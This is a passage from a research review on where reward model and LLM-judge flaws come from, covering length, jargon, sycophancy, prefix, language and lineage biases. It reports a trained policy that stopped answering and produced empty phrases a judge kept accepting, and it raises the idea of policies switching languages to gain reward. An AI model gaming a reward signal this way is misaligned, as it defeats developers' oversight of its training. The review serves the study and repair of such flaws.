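| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The standard deviation across seeds was at most 1.2 points, so chance differences between runs can't explain the large gaps. Implicit models did worse when the wording changed but the kind of task stayed the same, but they did better when the task changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage. Anyone who claims that implicit reward models generalise worse therefore has to specify the kind of change.

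Explicit models, too, lost nearly 9 points on the paraphrased and translated responses. The contrast between 98.8% and 51.5% comes from the mathematics problems in the original RewardBench, where correct and incorrect answers have different formats. That difference may explain part of the explicit models' high score.

### A rival explanation that failed

Other researchers had suggested a different reason why implicit reward models are weak. Raising a response's implicit score also raises the probability of generating it, so an implicit model might have to learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. Since producing an answer is often harder than checking one, this would put implicit models at a disadvantage.

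Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can rank answers correctly without learning to produce correct ones. It can score every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the constant in the implicit score. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 7.4. A language model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer could therefore rank answers perfectly while producing a correct one about seven times in a billion.

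They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. Implicit models ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, yet they generated no correct routes. A need to generate answers therefore can't be the general reason implicit models do worse.

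Razin and colleagues also tested two smaller differences between the designs. An implicit score uses the hidden representations at every token, while an explicit score uses only the one for the complete response. An implicit score also subtracts a reference model's log-probability. They trained explicit models on the representations at every token and implicit models without a reference model, but neither change accounted for the gap.

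This is unusually strong evidence about the cause of a flaw because it combines a proof that derives the failure from one design choice with an experiment in which changing that choice removed the failure on paraphrases. The proof covers only one-word responses and fixed representations, but the experiments used longer responses and trained all of the weights. On this evidence, scoring with log-probabilities causes the failure, and developers can avoid it without giving up preference pairs or the Bradley-Terry loss.

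### Whether flaws cross to generative judges

A generative judge may never have been trained on preference pairs, so a reward model's flaw that also appears in judges is unlikely to come only from fitting scores to pairs. Some flaws appear in both reward models and judges, such as the sensitivity to misleading code comments that Wu and colleagues found. Razin and colleagues tested judges that use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score, and found that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also held for these judges.

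In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a response, and decide whether the response matches the reference. They noticed a problem when a policy they were training stopped answering questions and produced only empty phrases, which the judge kept accepting. They then tested a range of judges on five benchmarks, using ten replies with no content.

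Acceptance rates varied widely between model families. Two Llama 3 models accepted roughly four in five of the empty replies, and the largest Qwen2.5 model accepted about two in three. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted around one in seven or eight, and OpenAI's o1 about one in 17. Rates also depended on the benchmark. Claude 4 Sonnet almost never accepted an empty reply on general questions, but accepted more than a quarter of them on competition mathematics. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges could behave differently.

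Among Qwen2.5 models, acceptance of empty replies did not rise or fall steadily with size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but it isn't a useful exception because its verdicts on real answers agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance. Acceptance was high at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, low at 7 to 14 billion, and high again at 32 to 72 billion. Researchers who tested only two sizes could therefore have concluded that the flaw disappears with scale (3 and 7 billion) or that it emerges with scale (7 and 72 billion).

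Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate from 88% to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions. The prompt therefore caused much of the problem in mathematics, but something else must contribute on other questions. Having judges reason before the verdict and taking a majority vote of five did not reliably fix the problem either. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's overall acceptance rate from 67% to 51% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 13% to 40%.

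Extra training data worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000 judged answers. Each new example contained only the opening sentence of a solution and was labelled incorrect. None of them matched the empty replies used in the test. The table compares three judges with the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

| Training as a judge | Average acceptance of empty replies | Highest rate |
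|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 judged answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the fall in the average acceptance rate came before the special examples were added, though the untrained judge also had a different prompt. The special examples mainly reduced the worst cases, and agreement with human verdicts stayed about the same. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on the enlarged dataset also accepted fewer than 1% of empty replies on average. A modest amount of data could thus nearly remove a flaw that seemed widespread among judges, at least for these ten replies and others like them.

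Judges can also have flaws that follow their lineage. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports on judges that assess text and images together. When four Qwen-based models judged one another, 9 of the 12 pairings showed a positive bias toward the model being judged. If each pairing were an independent coin flip, 9 or more would come out positive about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a family preference is suggestive at best. LLaVA-1.5, from another family, tended to favour its successors, which reuse parts of its training data.

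### Process reward models

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, also have weaknesses that differ from model to model. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public models on 4,687 chains of mathematical reasoning, using changes that should not affect whether a step is correct. Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to changes in position, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM were most sensitive to inflated step counts. A model with higher accuracy on unmodified solutions could be less robust to these changes.

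*Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines two process reward models, one from Qwen and one from Skywork. Both reliably ignored style changes that kept the meaning, but they missed different logical errors. The Qwen model failed to penalise reasoning that belonged to a different question, though it partly detected invented reasoning. The Skywork model showed the opposite pattern.

Both studies surveyed finished models, so they can't show whether these weaknesses come from scoring individual steps, from the base models or from the training data. To separate these causes, researchers could train two reward models from the same base model on the same solutions: a process reward model with labels for each step, and an outcome reward model with labels for the final answer. If only the process reward model became sensitive to the number of steps, training on step labels would be the likely cause.

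## Changing the training data while holding the architecture fixed

Researchers can also use matched training to vary the preference pairs while keeping the base model and the scoring method fixed. A flaw learned from one dataset should disappear when they train on another. A flaw present in most preference data should reappear with most datasets, and one that doesn't depend on the data should appear even when the pairs don't favour it. The datasets need to be the same size, because in the matched runs on inherited values the number of pairs mattered more than their source.

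### Auditing the data before blaming the model

Some flaws are visible in the preference pairs before anyone trains a model. An audit measures how often annotators prefer responses with a given feature, then compares that rate with the reward model's.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreeable language. For each feature, they created 100 counterfactual pairs using the double rewriting introduced in *RATE*, and had three people judge each pair. Four reward models scored the same pairs. Two were built on Gemma and two on Llama, but all four were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork.

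People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1% on average. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The human figures come from about 90 pairs each, excluding ties and split votes, so their margins of error are 8 to 10 points, much smaller than either gap.

The people in this test did not label the training data, so the audit also needs the training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs, and the results suggest different explanations for different features:

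- Jargon: when only one response used jargon, it was the preferred one 54.4% of the time. The reward models' rate of 47.5% is much closer to this than to the 20.9% in the test, so they may simply have learned what the training data contained.
- List formatting: the response with a list was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. The reward models chose it in 89.5% of the test pairs, but people in the test chose it about as often, so it's hard to call this a flaw.
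- Length: the correlation between length and preference in the training pairs was close to the one among people in the test, who mostly preferred the shorter version. A simple imbalance in the labels therefore doesn't explain why the reward models preferred the longer one.

These rates are only a rough guide because the responses in a training pair differ in many ways. For example, responses with jargon may win slightly more often because experts use jargon, whereas the people in the test compared responses that differed only in jargon.

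Reward models can prefer agreeable language about as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual pairs. People preferred the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. Yet the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 40.6% of the pairs, when random choices would disagree on 50%. Three chatbots used as generative judges preferred the agreeable version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

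Comparing a reward model's win rate with annotators' choices can also make the model look worse than it is. Suppose annotators prefer jargon 54.4% of the time on every topic. A reward model that fits this perfectly will score jargon 0.18 higher, since $\sigma(0.18) \approx 0.54$. The version with jargon will therefore win every counterfactual pair, even though the model has learned the annotators' preference exactly. A fairer comparison uses the average of $\sigma(\text{score gap})$, which is how often the model predicts annotators will prefer the feature. Taking the majority of three judgements, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem, because a feature that annotators consistently prefer 54.4% of the time wins only about 57% of three-person votes. But this effect only exaggerates preferences annotators already have, so it can't explain why a model favours long responses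 when annotators dislike them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the five features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, based on average correlations of +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. The signs differ, so on average the models favoured features that people slightly disliked, rather than just exaggerating people's tastes.

### Changing the data to test the explanation

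To test whether data could change these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues continued training the same four reward models on 500 to 1,000 extra examples per feature. Most of these were new pairs in which the rejected response had the feature and the preferred one didn't. The table shows how much less often the reward models then chose the version with the feature.

| Feature | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
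|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 |
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 |
| Agreeable language | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 |

All five rates fell, though the drops for list formatting and agreeable language could be due to chance. Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. These results show that a small amount of data can shift a reward model's preferences. They don't show that the original data caused those preferences, because new examples could also suppress a preference that came from the base model.

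An audit may also identify the wrong pairs as the source of a flaw. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each training pair depended on surface features by rewording or reformatting the preferred response and measuring how far the reward model's scores moved. They then gave the most sensitive pairs less weight in training. When they set the weights once, before training, accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark was 66.4%, below the 69.0% they got with no correction. When they kept updating the weights during training, accuracy rose to 73.1%. They explain that an untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts that the weights are supposed to correct. The comparison used one dataset and one base model, Qwen3-4B, but it suggests that which pairs encourage a shortcut depends partly on what the model has already learned.

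### Which pairs a reward model has to memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova looked for the source of reward models' flaws by training many reward models on overlapping parts of the same data. They used two datasets in which people chat with language models and mark the responses they prefer. PRISM has 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 people, and the English part of COMMUNITY they used has 137,000 from about 770.

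For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models from the same base model, Llama 3.2 1B, on different random subsets. Each pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other five. They split the data by person, so that no one's conversations appeared in both a model's training data and its held-out data.

This design makes it possible to measure counterfactual memorisation, which is how much better reward models do on a pair because they trained on it. If $p$ is the probability that a reward model assigns to the annotator's actual choice, then

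$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

Here are three pairs with invented numbers:

| The annotator preferred | Average $p$, 20 models trained on the pair | Average $p$, 5 models not trained on it | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full answer to a vague one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" to three paragraphs | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
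| One political view to its opposite | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

Models trained without the annotator's choice for the second pair predict that the long response will win. Models trained with it get the pair right, so they must have memorised an exception to what they learned elsewhere. The first and third pairs have the same CM, but one is easy even without training on it, while the other remains uncertain even after training.

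Verhoeven and colleagues therefore plot every pair on a memorisation map, with the first average on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. Easy pairs are at the top right and memorised ones at the bottom right. In both datasets, most pairs are near the top right, and pairs with high CM are rare.

To find out what distinguishes the memorised pairs, the researchers labelled each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and emotional tone, and added the datasets' own information about users and responses. They then trained a small network to predict a pair's position on the map from these features, and used a standard method to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The features explained 39% of the variation in CM for PRISM and 33% for COMMUNITY.

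### Shortcuts from one dataset and from both

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model wrote each response. Responses in the first turn of a conversation came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour responses from those that users usually preferred. The reward models had to memorise the cases in which users preferred a response from a usually unpopular model. They could not learn to favour particular language models from COMMUNITY, because a single model wrote all of its responses. A reward model's preference for the style of particular chatbots may therefore depend on whether its training pairs mix responses from several chatbots.

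In COMMUNITY, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. These people's prompts covered similar topics to everyone else's, in similarly good English. They differed in that almost all had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through the group's prompts and preferences. But CM would also be high if the group's choices were just less predictable, or if these people wanted something different from the majority. Education and recruitment wave overlap so much that the data can't separate their effects.

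In both datasets, the reward models usually got a held-out pair right when the preferred response was longer or more complex, but tended to need training on that pair when it was shorter or simpler. In both, they also did better when the preferred response complied with the user's request than when it refused. The evidence on compliance comes mainly from PRISM, because the two responses in a COMMUNITY pair seldom differed in this way.

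Sycophancy predicted little overall in either dataset, except for unquestioning acceptance of the user's framing. When only the preferred response accepted the framing this way, the reward models did worse on held-out pairs, so they seem to have underestimated how often users would choose such responses. This is some evidence against the idea that training on comparisons always produces a reward model that overvalues agreement, although accepting a user's framing isn't the same as endorsing a wrong answer.

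On both datasets, training on a pair also helped most when the user had a strong preference, even though a reward model would gain more by using its capacity to memorise difficult cases. The training loss for PRISM included preference strength, which could have produced this pattern, but the loss for COMMUNITY did not include it.

These features came from a list drawn up in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to find others using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the difference between two responses with a few features from a larger set. Verhoeven and colleagues built a version with 32 features, about four of them active for each pair, and had a language model describe each feature in words. In PRISM, the memorised pairs often had very short preferred responses, sometimes a single word, which fits the result for length.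 However, Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the features Movva and colleagues reported, and many of their own features were near duplicates. The features researchers find in a dataset may therefore depend on how they search it.

### How far the results from a small base model extend

These reward models were small, with 1 billion parameters, and not strong. They ranked 63% of held-out pairs correctly in PRISM and 69% in COMMUNITY. Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes through the data to study memorisation, although accuracy was highest after one pass, at 65% and 72%. Developers who stop after one pass might see less memorisation.

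To check the effect of size, Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, using fewer training runs. The larger models memorised slightly more and did little better on held-out pairs. Each pair's position on the map was strongly correlated between the two sizes, and the same groups of features mattered most. Verhoeven and colleagues say that this comparison can't support conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trained only about 2% as many weights as the full model has. According to earlier research, this probably reduced memorisation.

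Even the shared shortcuts may not come from the data alone. Every model in the main experiment was trained from Llama 3.2 1B, which could have contributed a bias towards long responses. The two datasets also have similar designs, in which people judge responses to their own prompts. Training a second base model on both datasets, and both base models on a third dataset of a different kind, would help separate these explanations.

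### A preference that reversed between datasets

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) varied both the base model and the training data. They tested whether starting a response with a statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." changed the response's score. These reward models read two responses together, in both orders, so the researchers could give them the same response twice with different prefixes. An unbiased model would choose each prefix half the time.

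They first trained seven base models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, on comments from a Reddit forum for legal advice, where the preferred comment was the one with more upvotes. Averaged over the gender comparisons, the favoured version won between 86% and 98% of the time, depending on the base model. The reward model based on Llama 2 7B chose a response with "I am a woman." over the same response without a prefix 98.8% of the time, and over the same response with "I am a man." about 90% of the time. Putting "I am a woman." before the worse of two different responses lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, from 79%. Using "I am black." instead lowered it by 15 points.

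Kumar and colleagues then trained on three more Reddit forums and on Anthropic's preference data, in which a language model wrote the responses. After dropping the smallest base model for its low accuracy, they found these typical orders of preference:

| Training data | Gender prefixes, most to least preferred | Race prefixes, most to least preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Four Reddit forums | woman, man, none | black, hispanic, white, none |
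| Anthropic | none, woman, man (last two close) | none and white about equal, hispanic, black |

The results for race were noisier than those for gender, but the order of preference was nearly reversed from the Reddit data to Anthropic's, with no prefix going from least to most preferred. The claim that reward models favour responses from people who say they are black holds for the Reddit data but not for Anthropic's. The broader claim that such statements affect scores holds for both, although the effect on accuracy was much weaker for the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. Some of the change is reasonable, since a personal introduction suits a Reddit comment but looks odd in a chatbot's reply.

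The base models provide further evidence that the data caused these preferences. Before any preference training, Kumar and colleagues asked each base model which of two responses was better, and the models' preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large, for instance, strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, all of them had similar preferences. For inherited values, by contrast, a gap between base models survived training on the same pairs. A reward model can thus get one bias from its data and another from its base model, so researchers need to test each flaw separately.

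The experiment doesn't show what in the Reddit data caused the bias. An audit could check whether comments that begin with a personal statement attract more upvotes. The two sources also differ in topic, who wrote the responses and how people expressed their preferences, so any of these could explain the reversal.

Kumar and colleagues also changed the data directly, by adding three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and the original preference label, so that the prefixes no longer carried any information about quality. With Llama 2 7B, the only base model they tested this way, preferences between gender statements almost disappeared, and so did most of the effect on accuracy. The reward model still preferred responses without a prefix. Training with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training with gender prefixes did. Accuracy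 on ordinary pairs hardly changed.

### When the flaw is gone, weaker or unchanged

Researchers should compare reward models trained on different data by scoring the same counterfactual pairs with each model. If the flaw is absent from a competent model trained on new data, and an equivalence test confirms this, the approach doesn't make the flaw inevitable. If a bias reverses, as Kumar and colleagues found, that is even better evidence that the data determines its direction.

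If the flaw weakens when the training data changes, the result is harder to interpret because datasets differ in many ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which traces sycophancy through three preference datasets, reports that one consists mostly of examples about facts, while another has relatively more about morality, relationships and how users see themselves. Reward models trained on these datasets could differ in sycophancy because of the subjects covered, even if the annotators favored agreement equally.

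Researchers can learn more by changing one property of a dataset in steps. Suppose the longer response wins in 60% of the original pairs. They could remove pairs to create versions of equal size in which the longer response wins 60%, 50% and 40% of comparisons, then train a reward model on each. If the reward models prefer the longer version in 70%, 50% and 30% of counterfactual pairs, the bias follows the labels. If the rates are 70%, 68% and 66%, most of the bias comes from elsewhere.

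But balancing the labels can create a new bias. If longer responses are usually more thorough, they should win more than half the time, so a dataset in which they win exactly half penalises the longer of two equally thorough responses. A similar effect might explain why newer reward models trained on curated data penalise long answers.

If the flaw is unchanged, the datasets may still share its cause. Annotators for both may have the same preference, or the same chatbot may have written many of the responses. Auditing each dataset can detect this, and training on pairs whose labels consistently favor the response without the feature can test it. If the flaw reverses, the original labels could still be responsible. If it persists despite these labels in competent reward models built on several base models, the training or scoring method becomes the more likely cause.

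## Changing the task, the language and the people whose preferences count

A reward model can show a flaw on one kind of task but not another, so researchers have to repeat a test on other tasks before they call the flaw general. A flaw transfers between two tasks if it has the same direction, a similar size and the same trigger on both. Some of the flaws in Fein and colleagues' survey don't transfer. For example, Skywork-Llama-8B showed position bias on mathematics but not on BigBench.

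The size of a bias is easy to misjudge from how often it reverses the ranking of two responses. Suppose agreeing with the user adds 0.5 to a response's score on every task. An incorrect response that agrees with the user will then outscore a correct one that disagrees whenever the correct one would otherwise lead by less than 0.5. If the lead is that small on 40% of trivia questions and 5% of arithmetic questions, the reversal rates will be 40% and 5%, even though the bias is the same size. Researchers should therefore report the change in score as well as the reversal rate.

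A flaw's trigger is the property that changes the score. Suppose a user says Sydney is Australia's capital, and a reward model favours a response that agrees over one that corrects the mistake. The same model favours "What a moving poem" over useful criticism. Both results look like sycophancy, but the first could come from agreement with a claim and the second from a warm tone. Testing a warmly worded correction of the Sydney claim would help to separate the two.

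Most controlled tests use questions with checkable answers, so that researchers can set aside the ones a model gets wrong anyway. Poems and advice about a quarrel have no answer key, and agreeing with the user may be the best response. A multiple-choice answer can also consist entirely of agreement, while in a 600-word reply the agreement may take up one sentence. That sentence could affect the score less, or more if the rest of the reply builds on the user's mistake. We can therefore infer little about open-ended work from the sycophancy rates that Fein and colleagues measured on multiple-choice questions.

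### Rankings and biases that change with the task

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested their five main reward models on safety (1,183 pairs), moral norms (1,000 pairs) and ethics (24,920 pairs), and the ranking differed each time. Skywork-8B came first on safety (92.2%) but fourth on ethics. Eurus-RM-7B came first on moral norms (95.1%) but last on safety. InternLM2-7B came first on ethics (75.1%) but last on moral norms.

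Some of this reshuffling comes from the test format. INF-ORM-70B has the highest RewardBench score of the five but came last on ethics. This was because of the parts on utilitarianism and commonsense morality, where the original prompt caused most of the errors. It came first on the other three parts, about justice, duty and character.

A clearer case is Skywork-Gemma-27B, from the wider pool of 27 models. It scored 94.0 on RewardBench but only 64.9% on moral norms, while the smaller Skywork-8B scored 91.3% on moral norms. A high score on a general benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is competent at the task researchers want to examine for a flaw.

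In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found similar unevenness inside reward models. They trained small classifiers to predict properties of a response from a reward model's hidden representation. With GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the classifiers were right about harmlessness 90.9% of the time and helpfulness 71.1% of the time. With RM-Gemma-2B, the figures were 54.5% and 71.7%. The classifiers show what information the representation contains, but the reward model's score may not use all of it.

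Biases can even go in opposite directions on related topics. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the StereoSet sentence that went against a stereotype. The percentages are converted from Ghazaryan and Dönmez's log-odds, and a model with no preference would score 50%.

| Reward model | All pairs | Gender | Occupation | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49% | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% |
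| INF-ORM-70B | 47% | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 46% | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45% | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| InternLM2-7B | 59% | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% |

Skywork-8B looks unbiased overall only because its preference for stereotypes about gender and occupation cancels its preference against stereotypes about race and religion. The religion result comes from only 78 pairs, but the gender result also appears in the wider pool of models. Of 16 dedicated reward models (excluding chatbots trained with DPO), 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none significantly preferred the opposite. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven preferred its opposite.

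Even two tests of gender bias can give different results for the same model. ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between male and female versions of sentences in WinoGender, at least with the original prompt, yet in StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. Favouring "he" over "she" and favouring a stereotypical description are different behaviours, so a result for one doesn't transfer to the other.

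Ghazaryan and Dönmez also checked whether RewardBench scores predict these results. Across 24 models, the benchmark score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics, and 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes. Its correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, but this seems to come from mixing two kinds of model. DPO-trained chatbots had little gender bias in either direction, while dedicated reward models preferred the stereotype whatever their benchmark score. Among the 13 dedicated models with published scores, the correlation was +0.18, which is compatible with no relation.

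The race result has a similar weakness. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same base-model family, the link between benchmark score and racial stereotyping disappeared. Choosing a higher-scoring model from the same family may therefore not reduce it.

### Searching where two reward models disagree

A fixed benchmark covers only the prompts its designers thought of. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead let the reward models' disagreements determine the test cases. They took 1,000 prompts from a pool of rewritten benchmark questions and collected five responses to each from a set of 20 language models. Ten reward models then scored everything, and Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B, they selected the response pairs with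 the largest value of

$$\Big|\big[s_A(x,y_1)-s_A(x,y_2)\big]-\big[s_B(x,y_1)-s_B(x,y_2)\big]\Big|$$

Suppose reward model A scores two responses 0.9 and 0.3, and reward model B scores them 0.2 and 0.7. The gaps are 0.6 and −0.5, so the discrepancy is 1.1, large enough that the pair would probably be chosen. Ten response pairs for each of the 45 pairings of reward models gave 450 test cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each case was better. On a sample of 200 cases, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

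The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge in 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than on RewardBench 2 and came last with 24.9%, below an older DeBERTa-based model with 36.7%. In several of Luo and colleagues' examples, a reward model preferred a short answer to a detailed one that the judge considered better. They got nearly the same ranking with new samples of prompts and responses, but the rankings were unstable when they chose response pairs at random.

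The 24.9% is how often the model is right when it and another reward model rank a pair differently, so it doesn't mean that the model is wrong about three quarters of ordinary pairs. Exactly one model is right in each disagreement, so the average over all ten models should be about 50%, and it is 49.9%. The percentages may also depend on the rescaling, since a reward model that gives one response an extreme score will have smaller gaps between its other scores.

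This method can't detect a flaw that two reward models share to a similar degree. If A and B both score a padded response higher, by 0.6 and 0.5, the discrepancy is only 0.1 and the method won't select that pair of responses. With ten reward models, a flaw in five of them could produce disagreement in 25 of the 45 pairings. A flaw in nine could do so in only nine pairings, and a flaw of equal size in all ten would produce none. The method is good at finding differences between models, but detecting a flaw common to all of them requires an outside standard, such as people's judgements of counterfactual pairs.

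### Languages

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench to compare reward models across 23 languages. Generative judges scored an average of 3% lower than in English, and explicit and implicit reward models each scored more than 8% lower. Some of the drop may come from the translations, since the reward models did better on higher-quality translations.

The loss in accuracy varied by task, averaging 6.2 points on ordinary chat but only 2.3 on reasoning among the ten best models. Three models accounted for most of the chat loss. The two explicit models lost 20.8 and 10.3 points and the one implicit model lost 20.4, while all seven generative judges lost less than 3. Gureja and colleagues also found that the generative judges' verdicts differed from their English ones more often on chat than on reasoning and safety, where right answers are clearer. This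 is another reason not to assume that results from checkable questions hold for open-ended ones.

Changing the language can bias a reward model's scores as well as lower its accuracy. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four explicit reward models and four generative judges on the same content in 23 languages. The evaluators tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were usually near the top, with English, French and Italian near the bottom. The judges' averages differed by about half a point across languages on a scale from 1 to 5. The languages at the extremes were similar for all the evaluators, but the exact pattern varied, so the direction of the bias was more general than its size.

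Accuracy on preference pairs can't reveal this bias, because both responses in a pair are in the same language and the bias raises their scores equally. In the safety data, a Skywork reward model correctly ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. But with one cut-off score for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. The bias wouldn't affect best-of-N within one language, but a developer who keeps the highest-scoring responses across all languages would keep too many in some of them.

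The Bradley-Terry loss allows such a shift because it compares only responses to the same prompt. The loss is unlikely to be the only cause, though, because chatbots that grade responses showed the same tendency. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators gave higher scores when they were less certain about a text, but the text's language still affected the scores after they controlled for uncertainty.

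Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy could learn to switch languages to gain reward, but they didn't train one. Finding the same flaw in a reward model's scores on several tasks doesn't show that a policy would carry an exploit it learned on one task over to another. To show that, researchers would have to train a policy on one task and test it on another.

### Whose preferences count

Most benchmarks mark one response as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 items in which the best response depends on what the user wants. For each item, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model that could see all four then wrote a prompt for each one, designed to make that response the right choice. In an item about armed robbery, for example, a terse, formal response goes with a request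 for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so each item has 12 prompts.

This design gives a reward model no advantage for ranking the responses the same way for every prompt. A model that always prefers the longest response is right for one of the four prompts and wrong for the others. Any fixed ranking gives exactly 50% accuracy on pairs and 25% when the model picks the best of four. The table shows accuracy on pairs for four of the 24 models and set-ups that Zhou and Li tested.

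| Reward model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (explicit) | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (generative judge) | 70.9% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM (explicit) | 65.1% | 62.4% | 59.2% | 63.9% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO (implicit) | 56.4% | 56.0% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 55.4% |

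No model scored above 70.0% on pairs, and the best score for choosing among four responses was 49.3%. The weakness appears in all four kinds of task. Reasoning was the hardest for the explicit models. Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code were correct, so those responses differ mainly in style, and misjudged mathematics doesn't explain the result. They suggest that a proof or program leaves less room for stylistic variation, which would make the differences harder to detect.

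Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so 58% of the time. This measure is misleading by itself, since a reward model that ignored the prompt would score 100%. The two DPO-trained models in the main results scored 56% and 59% even though they barely adapted to what the user wanted.

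The items are synthetic and entirely in English. Zhou and Li inspected a 20% sample by hand, but some prompts may still fit more than one response. Asking people to match responses to prompts would show how far above 70% we could reasonably expect a reward model to score.

Users rarely spell out their preferences so clearly, and they also differ in their opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each reward model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores $r(q,c)$ for question $q$ into a distribution of opinions:

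$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Alignment with a group is 1 minus the average distance between the two distributions, where distance is expressed as a fraction of its maximum. The same groups tended to have the highest alignment with every reward model, and the rank correlation between models averaged 0.67. The ordering was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and barely consistent for citizenship (0.05). Overall, the reward models aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education.

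Elle found that the level of alignment, by contrast, depended mostly on the reward model. On a second dataset, it ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 for the respondents as a whole. Some of that variation could come from the scale of the scores. Two answers with scores of 1 and 0 get probabilities of 73% and 27%, but multiplying the scores by ten changes these to more than 99.99% and less than 0.01%, with the ranking unchanged.

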